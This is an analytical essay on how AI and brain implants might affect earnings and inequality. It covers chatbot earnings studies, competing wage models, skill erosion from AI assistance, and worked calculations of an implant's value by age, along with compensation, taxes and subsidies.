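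Humlum and Vestergaard linked their survey to Danish earnings records and compared how the pay of users and non-users changed after chatbots arrived. Two years after ChatGPT's launch, the average effects on earnings and hours were close to zero, and they could rule out average effects larger than 2% in either direction. Even people who used chatbots every day or reported large gains in productivity earned no more for it.

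Part of the explanation may be that 85% of users spent the time they saved on other tasks at work, so their employers got more work for the same wage. The earnings of users who changed occupation grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers, but these users were too few to affect the average, and people who switch may be more ambitious to begin with.

The earnings data are two years old, and AI agents have since become far more capable. But Bonin and colleagues also found no change in wages at adopting firms up to late 2025. These findings are a reason not to assume that people who produce more through enhancement will soon be paid more. They also weaken the fear that non-users will fall behind in pay, since people who didn't use chatbots kept up with those who did, at least in the first two years.

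### A model in which AI narrows the pay gap

Two years of data can't show what will happen over twenty, so economists use models. One of the most detailed is Althoff and Reichardt's, in which workers have five kinds of skill (manual, mathematical, social, technical and verbal), choose occupations, and learn by doing tasks slightly too hard for them. In the model, AI can make everyone faster at a task, take over the task, or simplify it by lowering the skill it requires.

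Simplification drives the result. Someone whose skill falls short of what a task requires is less productive at it:

productivity = e^(−0.044 × gap²)

The gap is how far a worker falls short in one skill, on a scale from 1 to 7, where 1 means fully qualified. Althoff and Reichardt estimated the 0.044 from the careers and test scores of Americans whom a survey has followed since 1979. The table shows what happens when AI lowers the requirement by one point, the most common change in their middle scenario.

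| Shortfall before AI | Productivity before | Productivity after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 1 point | 96% | 100% | 4% |
| 2 points | 84% | 96% | 14% |
| 3 points | 67% | 84% | 25% |

The least qualified workers gain most, and they can now compete for jobs that were out of reach. In the middle scenario, average wages rise by 28%, and the ratio of the 90th-percentile wage to the 10th-percentile wage falls by 24%. Wages at the very top barely change. Without simplification, inequality would rise slightly.

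When Althoff and Reichardt include the cost of adopting AI, inequality still falls, but by only 15%, and the average wage gain drops nearly to zero, at 0.3%. Such a large change from one assumption suggests that the direction of the effect on inequality is more trustworthy than the size of the wage gain.

Language models rated how far AI simplifies each task, which sounds circular, but job advertisements provide some outside support. Since 2022, they have required less expertise in the occupations where the economic model predicts the most simplification. A more serious limitation is that the model has no unemployment, so it leaves out graduates who can't find a first job. It also covers only wages, so it would miss any gains that went to the owners of AI companies.

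### A model in which AI widens it

Hidalgo-Pérez (2026), in *The AI-Driven Skill Premium*, reaches the opposite result. In that model, a worker has to check what AI produces, and checking takes expertise:

benefit from AI = AI's potential × (maximum benefit − cost of checking)

Workers with more expertise spend less time checking AI output. On a scale where a senior worker has expertise of 0.70, those above about 0.54 gain from AI and those below it lose. A junior at 0.15 loses more time to mistakes than AI saves. Workers with insecure jobs can also spend at most 8% of their working time learning, compared with 50% for those with savings and security. Over ten years, experts' real wages rise by 13.5% and those of a vulnerable group fall by 28.7%, which raises the ratio of expert wages to the vulnerable group's from 1.33 to 2.12.

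The two models differ mainly in what they assume about a worker who lacks the skill for a task. Althoff and Reichardt assume that AI supplies part of the missing skill, while Hidalgo-Pérez assumes that AI is of little use to someone who can't tell when it is wrong. The experiment with consultants supports both assumptions, since AI helped on tasks it could handle and did harm on others.

More tasks may fit the first description as AI becomes more reliable, but Hidalgo-Pérez assumes that checking gets harder as AI improves, because its output becomes more sophisticated. This is plausible for a legal argument or the design of a large program, but less so where a mistake shows up at once or a second AI system can find it. The threshold is also based on experiments with AI from 2023. Althoff and Reichardt's assumption therefore seems to fit most everyday office tasks better, while Hidalgo-Pérez's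 seems to fit work where errors are serious and hard to spot.

If AI becomes reliable enough, though, an employer may not need the less skilled worker either. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* describes this case, in which the wages of replaceable workers fall while AI spreads. The wages of people who build AI grow faster than the economy, so taxing those wages could keep the replaceable workers at their old standard of living. The tax rate would rise at first and later fall, because as the economy grows, a smaller share of the winners' pay can cover the same loss.

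Training can also change the outcome. *Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) presents a model in which using AI takes special expertise, and AI widens the pay gap less when more workers have that expertise.

### Does using AI weaken people's own skills?

Novices learn partly by struggling with work that is slightly too hard, and AI lets them skip the struggle. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, by Liu and colleagues, reports randomised trials with 1,222 people. Some had an AI assistant for about ten minutes and then lost it, while others worked alone throughout. In the first experiment, on mathematics, both groups then attempted the same problems without help. The AI group solved 57% of them, compared with 73% for the other group. The AI group also skipped 20% of the problems, while the other group skipped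 11%, according to *The give-up reflex*, an article about the trials. The Decoder's *Just ten minutes of using AI as an answer machine* reports the same pattern for reading comprehension.

Ten minutes is too short for anyone to lose a skill. The trials more likely show that people try less hard just after losing help, an effect that might wear off by the next day. This drop in effort would matter more if it happened every day for years, because people who give up early learn less.

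The assistants' design may be part of the problem. In *AI Assistants Overassist*, Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026) compared AI and human teachers on debugging, mathematics and brain teasers. The AI teachers stepped in earlier and more often, and tended to give the whole solution where people gave a hint. Developers could change this behavior, although users in a hurry may prefer the solution.

In Meng's theory, able people get more out of AI, so they use it more, practise less and lose their unaided ability faster, until they are less able without AI than people who started out weaker. Nobody has observed such a reversal. It depends on Meng's assumptions that practice falls as AI use rises and that deliberate practice does not make up the difference. Althoff and Reichardt's model includes a milder form of the same effect, in which workers learn less from simplified tasks, and this lost learning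 lowers average wages slightly more than simplification directly raises them.

Skill erosion from using an AI tool does harm only when people have to work without the tool or catch its mistakes. An implant that linked its user to an AI model would carry the same risk, and might also make it harder for the user to practise without help.

### Will AI overtake people before implants spread?

In work done on a computer, AI will very probably advance faster than brain implants. In a 2025 test that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite, AI matched or beat professionals nearly half the time on a set of economically valuable tasks. By late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Hidalgo-Pérez uses measurements by the evaluation group METR to estimate that AI's capabilities double about every ten months. Brain implants have advanced far more slowly, and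 none has yet improved a healthy person's thinking.

AI can outperform people at many tasks without replacing them, and forecasts of its economic effect are much more modest than its test results. Althoff and Reichardt cite a 2026 Forecasting Research Institute survey in which economists expected moderate AI progress to raise annual growth from 2.4% to 2.9%, adding a total of 23.4 percentage points of growth by 2050. Growing at 2.9% instead of 2.4% for 25 years would make an economy about 13% larger than it would otherwise have been. That is less than half the 28% wage gain in Althoff and Reichardt's model, which they consider close to the 23.4 points even though the two figures measure different things. AI experts' forecasts imply 85.7 points of extra growth, which means annual growth of about 4% on the same baseline.

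Some countries have had even 4% growth with nearly everyone in work. If these forecasts are right, people will still have jobs in which an enhancement could raise their earnings. But the forecasts could easily be too low, given how quickly AI is improving.

The financial value of an implant to a worker depends heavily on when AI takes over the job. Suppose an implant raises the pay of someone earning $50,000 by 4%, or $2,000 a year, the kind of modest gain that seems likely from a small rise in ability. At a discount rate of 3%, the extra pay is worth about $34,800 over 25 years, but only about $17,100 if AI takes over the work after ten years and $9,200 if it does so after five. If the implant cost anything like the $150,000 price of the Argus II retinal implant, a healthy worker would lose money even over the full 25 years.

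The two models also differ on what an implant would be worth. If AI mostly simplifies tasks, it lowers the reward for ability, and an implant that improved reading or writing would lose the most, because verbal skills fall furthest in value in Althoff and Reichardt's model. If the scarce skill is checking AI's work, an implant that helped people absorb and judge information faster could be worth more than it would be today. But it would have to be a better option than using more AI for the checking, which needs no surgery and improves every few months.

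Better AI makes an implant more valuable to someone who can't speak or move, because it improves the software that decodes brain signals and lets the user do more with each command. Healthy people may get most of their cognitive help from software that doesn't require an implant, so patients may remain the main users of brain implants for longer than the companies hope.

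## How might gains and losses fall on people of different ages?

An implant that costs the same at every age is worth most to young people, because they have more working years in which to earn the money back. Nobody has the data to say how large the difference would be, but the table illustrates what it depends on, using assumed values for every input.

| Input | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Price of the implant, with surgery | One year's earnings, in a single payment |
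| Rise in earnings | 10%, starting straight away |
| How long the rise lasts | Until retirement at 65 |
| Discount rate | 3% a year |
| Pay without the implant | Constant after inflation |
| Tax, time off work, maintenance, bodily harm | None |

The 10% is generous, at the top of the range that past improvements in ability suggest for a healthy adult. The price is a round number, but a plausible one. *Neuralink targets $1bn revenue by 2031* (Law, 2025) reports that the company's investor documents assume $50,000 per surgery. Full-time American workers earned a median of $1,232 a week in the third quarter of 2026, or about $64,000 a year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Usual Weekly Earnings of Wage and Salary Workers* (2026).

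### The same implant at 25, 45 and 55

Extra pay that arrives every year for a fixed number of years is an annuity, and its present value has a standard formula. Measured in years' earnings,

net gain = g × (1 − (1 + r)^(−n)) / r − c

Here g is the rise in earnings, r the discount rate, n the number of years until 65, and c the price. A 45-year-old has 20 years left, so the extra pay is worth 0.10 × 14.88, or 1.49 years' earnings. Subtracting the price leaves a gain of 0.49 years' earnings.

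| Age | Working years left | Value of the extra pay | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 | 2.31 | +1.31 |
| 35 | 30 | 1.96 | +0.96 |
| 45 | 20 | 1.49 | +0.49 |
| 55 | 10 | 0.85 | −0.15 |

A 25-year-old on median American pay gains about $84,000 by buying the implant, while a 55-year-old on the same pay loses about $9,400. The implant pays for itself after about 12 working years, so nobody over 53 has a financial reason to buy one.

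Economists have used the same reasoning for ordinary technologies. In a model by Lehr (2023), older workers adopt fewer new technologies because they have less time to benefit from what they learn, so an ageing workforce adopts more slowly on average. In *The Economics of Has-beens*, MacDonald and Weisbach (2004) argue that older workers lose even if they sensibly decide not to update their skills, because each advance makes their old skills less valuable. Experience protects them only in part, and the effect can be strong enough for older people to earn less than younger ones in the same occupation.

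Actual pay varies with age and occupation, which changes the results when the implant's price is fixed in dollars. Americans aged 55 to 64 earn more than the overall median, so a typical 55-year-old would lose only about $3,000 on a $64,000 implant. Occupation makes a bigger difference. At 45, a typical manager or professional would gain about $65,000 from the same implant, while a typical service worker would not quite break even.

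### When everyone adopts

In the example so far, only one person has bought the implant. We also assume that half of each user's 10% rise in pay comes from producing more and half from winning customers and promotions that other people would have had. If everyone adopts, each person takes 5% from others and loses 5% to them, so their pay rises by 5% instead of 10%. Someone who refuses while everyone else adopts loses 5%.

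| Age | Only this person adopts | Everyone adopts | Everyone else adopts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | +1.31 | +0.16 | −1.16 |
| 35 | +0.96 | −0.02 | −0.98 |
| 45 | +0.49 | −0.26 | −0.74 |
| 55 | −0.15 | −0.57 | −0.43 |

The 45-year-old who buys the implant is worse off by 0.26 years' earnings than if it had never existed. Refusing it while others buy it would mean losing 0.74 years' earnings, so the 45-year-old buys it anyway. A 55-year-old loses less by refusing than by buying, but either choice leaves them worse off than if the implant had never existed.

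In practice, most people over 53 would not adopt, so adopters would have fewer rivals until the older non-adopters retired. If workers were spread evenly between 25 and 65 and every newcomer adopted, this would reduce the 45-year-old's loss from 0.26 to about 0.18.

*Enhancement and Obsolescence* (Sparrow, 2015) describes the same trap, in which it can be rational both to adopt an enhancement and to prefer a world where nobody could have it. Sparrow suggests that people might collectively prohibit enhancements that their users can't update. In this illustration, only workers under about 34 gain when everyone adopts, so if workers' ages are evenly spread, more than three-quarters would do better under a ban. But everyone who started work later would adopt at 25 and gain. A majority of today's workers could therefore vote to ban something that would benefit every later cohort.

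These results assume that half the implant's gain is taken from other people. The closest thing anyone has measured is the return to schooling. Part of that return is signalling, meaning that employers pay for a diploma as evidence of ability the person already had. In *Signaling and Employer Learning with Instruments*, Aryal, Bhuller and Lange used differences in Norwegian compulsory schooling laws to separate the two parts. They estimate that education raises a person's pay by 7.9%, of which 70% reflects higher productivity and 30% signalling. If 30% of the implant's gain were taken from other people, the 45-year-old would end up 0.04 years' earnings ahead when everyone adopted it, but would end up behind if the share exceeded about a third. The comparison is loose, because an implant would take work from rivals mainly by making its user faster, while a diploma does so by changing what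 employers believe.

### Could the winners pay the losers?

Some people lose their jobs as well as their place in the ranking. In the earlier example of an occupation that shrinks from 100,000 workers to 20,000 over 30 years, about 46,900 were displaced (46,862 before rounding). If each loses 1.4 years' earnings, as American men did in mass layoffs when unemployment was low, the total is

46,862 × 1.4 ≈ 65,600 years' earnings

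That is about $4.2 billion at median American earnings. A 25-year-old adopter gains 1.31 years' earnings, so the gains of roughly 50,000 adopters of that age would cover it. It would take about 135,000 adopters aged 45.

Davis and von Wachter discounted the losses at 5%, while the illustration uses 3% for the gains. If the losses were also discounted at 3%, the same steady loss over 20 years would come to about 1.67 years' earnings per worker, and the number of young adopters needed would rise to about 60,000. Men laid off in a deep recession lost 2.8 years' earnings even when discounted at 5%, and losses that large would raise the number needed to about 100,000.

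A change passes the Kaldor-Hicks test, named after the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off. For example, 100,000 adopters aged 25 could fully compensate the displaced workers by each giving up half of their gain. Feldman explains in *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* that the test requires only that such payments be possible. If the winners actually made them, the change would be a Pareto improvement, in which at least one person gains and nobody loses. Hicks did not think that losers should always receive compensation, but he wanted economists to be more explicit about which policies could provide it.

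How displaced workers fare depends on whether they are compensated. A worker on median pay who lost 1.4 years' earnings would need about $90,000 to make up the loss. For most of its history, American wage insurance would have covered at most $10,000 of that.

Timing is one obstacle to compensating displaced workers. They need money in the first year, but an adopter takes 12 years to recover the price of the implant. A government would have to borrow to pay the workers and then tax the adopters later, when the adopters might have moved abroad or found that AI had taken over their work.

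In the illustration, 20,000 people do the work of 100,000, so each has to produce five times as much, yet their pay rises by only 10%. Most of the benefit must then go to customers, through lower prices, or to employers. Even if all 20,000 were 25 and gave up their entire gain in tax, this would cover only about 40% of the losses. Compensation on this scale would have to come mainly from company profits or general taxation.

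### Why the best tax may be temporary

Governments also can't see who gained. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2022) model this problem in *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, where robots replace routine workers and make non-routine workers more productive. If the state could charge each kind of worker a separate fixed tax, it could always share out the gains from better technology. In reality it observes only income, so a highly productive worker can earn a routine worker's income in a few hours and collect the help meant for routine workers. This limits how generous that help can be. An enhanced surveyor could do the same by working part-time.

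Taxing robots narrows the pay gap, which makes this less tempting, but it also weakens young people's incentive to learn non-routine work. Older workers have already chosen their occupations and can no longer retrain, so helping them doesn't distort that choice. The best tax therefore lasts only while they are still working. A summary on VoxEU, an economics website, gives rates of 7% in the first decade, 3% in the second, 1% in the third and zero after that.

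*Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2024) reaches a similar answer with a different model, in which the tax is meant to soften short-run disruption. Its formulas give taxes of 5 to 10% on automation and trade, phased out over time.

Such a tax would not raise enough to fully compensate the displaced workers. At 7% on 50,000 implants, it would raise 3,500 years' earnings, about 5% of what they lose. It would help them mostly by supporting their pay and slowing the change. Each 25-year-old adopter would pay 0.07 years' earnings out of a gain of 1.31. Applying either model to implants assumes that implants compete with unenhanced workers much as robots compete with routine workers.

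### Changing the price, the effect and the speed

The table changes one input at a time, with only one person adopting. Dollar prices are converted at $64,000 a year.

| Change | Age 25 | Age 45 | Age 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1.31 | +0.49 | −0.15 |
| Price of $10,500 | +2.15 | +1.32 | +0.69 |
| Price of $50,000 | +1.53 | +0.71 | +0.07 |
| Price of $150,000 | −0.03 | −0.85 | −1.49 |
| Earnings rise by 3% | −0.31 | −0.55 | −0.74 |
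| Earnings rise by 20% | +3.62 | +1.98 | +0.71 |
| Implant works for only ten years | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| Implant arrives ten years later | +0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Someone else pays 30% of the price | +1.61 | +0.79 | +0.15 |
| Discount rate of 5% | +0.72 | +0.25 | −0.23 |

The lowest price, $10,500, is an early estimate of what a Neuralink operation would cost to provide, including exams, parts and labour. Becker's Spine Review's *The costs behind Elon Musk's Neuralink clinical trials* also reports an expected cost to insurers of $40,000, so a buyer is unlikely to pay as little as $10,500. The highest price is what the Argus II retinal implant cost, and at that price even a 25-year-old does not gain.

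**Working life of the implant.** The illustration assumes that the implant lasts 40 years. It has to last more than 12 to be worth buying at any age, and one that failed after ten would be as bad a purchase at 25 as at 55. The longest anyone has had the first version of the Stentrode is a little over five years. Tu finds that information from implants surgeons have removed is also limited, so there is little basis for predicting when implants will fail.

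An implant can also lose value while it still works, because newer users have better ones. Sparrow calls the result an "enhanced rat race", in which each cohort of enhanced people has to compete with a better-equipped one a few years later. The period when people are at their best relative to others, now perhaps 20 to 30 years, could shrink to two or three years in their early twenties. If the 10% advantage faded at a constant rate of more than about 7% a year, even the 25-year-old would lose money.

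Sparrow assumes that enhancements improve about as fast as consumer electronics, and concedes that obsolescence would be tolerable if progress were slow. So far, brain implants have improved much more slowly than phones. The argument also applies best to benefits that depend largely on outperforming other people, since a user whose memory has improved keeps that improvement even if someone else's memory improves more. But software updates would not solve the problem if a newer implant needed different electrodes and scar tissue prevented a second operation.

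If the implant is delayed by ten years, the 25-year-old loses most, about 0.60 years' earnings. The 45-year-old loses the entire gain of 0.49 years' earnings, because at 55 the implant is no longer worth buying. But if the old occupation declined over 60 years instead of 30, the displaced workers' total loss would fall from 65,600 to about 19,200 years' earnings. If this slower decline also made every adopter wait ten years, 50,000 people aged 25 would lose about 30,000 years' earnings between them. On these numbers the slower path is better overall, but it would be worse with more than about 78,000 25-year-old adopters.

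Neuralink's plans suggest that the race would start in a few occupations at most. In its investor documents, the company projects 20,000 implants by 2031, fewer than one for every 6,000 full-time workers in the United States, and it intends them for patients.

China offers the first examples of shared payment for brain implants. According to Sixth Tone's *China Performs First Brain Implant Procedure Under State Pricing* (2025), research money covered the whole operation for a patient surnamed Liu, the first person whose implant surgery a Chinese hospital billed under the new state prices. A healthy buyer might be offered something closer to Huahui Bao, a commercial insurance plan backed by the city government, which Jin (2026) describes in *Shanghai Hospital Performs World's First Commercial BCI Implant Surgery Using Homegrown Device*. The plan pays 30% of eligible device costs, up to 150,000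 yuan (about $21,000) a year.

In the illustration, a 30% subsidy on the whole price would mean people could break even after 8 working years instead of 12, and buying would make sense up to the age of 57. But at 55 the implant would add only 0.85 years' earnings, while its full cost would still be one year's earnings, so taxpayers would lose more than the user gained. A government might accept that loss to treat older workers fairly, though it could give them the same money as cash instead.

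Sparrow doubts that any state could afford to keep everyone up to date. In the illustration, replacing each worker's implant every ten years would cost nearly 12% of pay a year, more than the implant adds. An implant that lasted 20 years would cost a little under 7% a year, and universal funding could pay for itself if the gains came from higher output.

### Interventions available only before birth

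No current worker could gain directly from an enhancement that works only before birth. Suppose a treatment costs parents one year's earnings and raises their child's pay by 10% from age 25 to 65. The extra pay starts more than 25 years after the parents have paid. Discounted to the year of birth, the total extra pay is worth 1.10 years' earnings, so the net gain is only 0.10 years' earnings, and all of it goes to the child.

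Current workers might still lose a little. If half the gain comes from others, as assumed earlier, and every child is treated from now on, someone aged 25 today would compete with treated workers from age 50 and lose about 0.05 years' earnings. Anyone over 40 would retire before the first treated cohort started work. People born the year before the treatment appeared would lose the most, nearly half a year's earnings by the same calculation, because they would compete with treated cohorts for their whole careers.

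Children whose genes are edited for enhancement could lose out to children edited later. Sparrow (2019), in *Yesterday's Child*, argues that gene editing must improve rapidly before it is worth discussing as an enhancement, and that such rapid improvement would make each year's enhanced children obsolete. An adult can wait for a better implant, but parents who wait for better gene editing must also delay having the child. *Towards Realism about Genetic Enhancement* (2019), a commentary on Sparrow's paper, recounts that the first babies with edited DNA were born in China in 2018, in an experiment that was widely condemned. Gene editing for enhancement is still far beyond present technology.

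### What families pass on

People whose parents can pay for an implant can adopt one earlier than people who have to save for it. A 25-year-old with that help can adopt immediately, while one who saves 10% of their pay each year at 3% interest will need about nine years. Discounted back to age 25, adopting at 34 is worth 0.77 years' earnings, compared with 1.31 for adopting straight away. The person who has to save therefore loses more than half a year's earnings, even though both implants are bought at full price.

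Borrowing would close the gap only if the interest rate were low. At 10%, the yearly interest on a loan of one year's earnings equals the entire rise in pay, so the borrower never gains. People without savings or a parent to guarantee the loan are the most likely to face such rates. A public loan at 3% would remove this disadvantage if borrowers did not have to repay it when the implant failed, and it would cost the state much less than buying the implants.

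Losses can pass down a family too. In the Canadian study of firm closures, displaced workers' sons earned 9% less. If one of these sons were compared with an adopter's son whose implant raised his earnings by 10%, the adopter's son would earn about 21% more, though neither had caused the difference. If edited genes also passed to grandchildren, a family's early advantage could last without further payment, although newer edits might overtake it.

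### Which inputs matter most

The implant's effect on earnings matters most, because it determines whether anyone gains at all. At a price of one year's earnings, the implant has to raise pay by at least 4.3% for a 25-year-old to break even, 6.7% for a 45-year-old and 11.7% for a 55-year-old. A modest gain in ability would most likely raise pay by a low single-digit percentage, which is below all three thresholds. If pay rose by 3%, the price would have to fall below about $44,000 for the 25-year-old to gain and below about $16,000 for the 55-year-old. Raising the discount rate to 5% changes the size of the gains but not which of these three people gain.

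Insurers have not yet priced the bodily risk of implants. *China's Invasive Brain Chip Surgery Get Insurance Coverage for First Time* (Deng, 2026) describes a policy that covers accidents during implant surgery, but only at one hospital and for particular procedures and devices. Insurers would need claims data from long-term follow-up before they could offer a standard product. A healthy 25-year-old would carry this unpriced risk for the longest, so the gain of 1.31 is an overestimate for the group that seems to benefit most.

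The least certain input is the share of the gain that comes at other people's expense. Researchers will learn how long implants last and how often they cause harm by following people who already have them, but they can't measure this share until many healthy people in the same occupation use implants. When everyone adopts, a 45-year-old ends up 0.49 years' earnings ahead if the share is zero, and everyone loses the full price of the implant if it is 100%.
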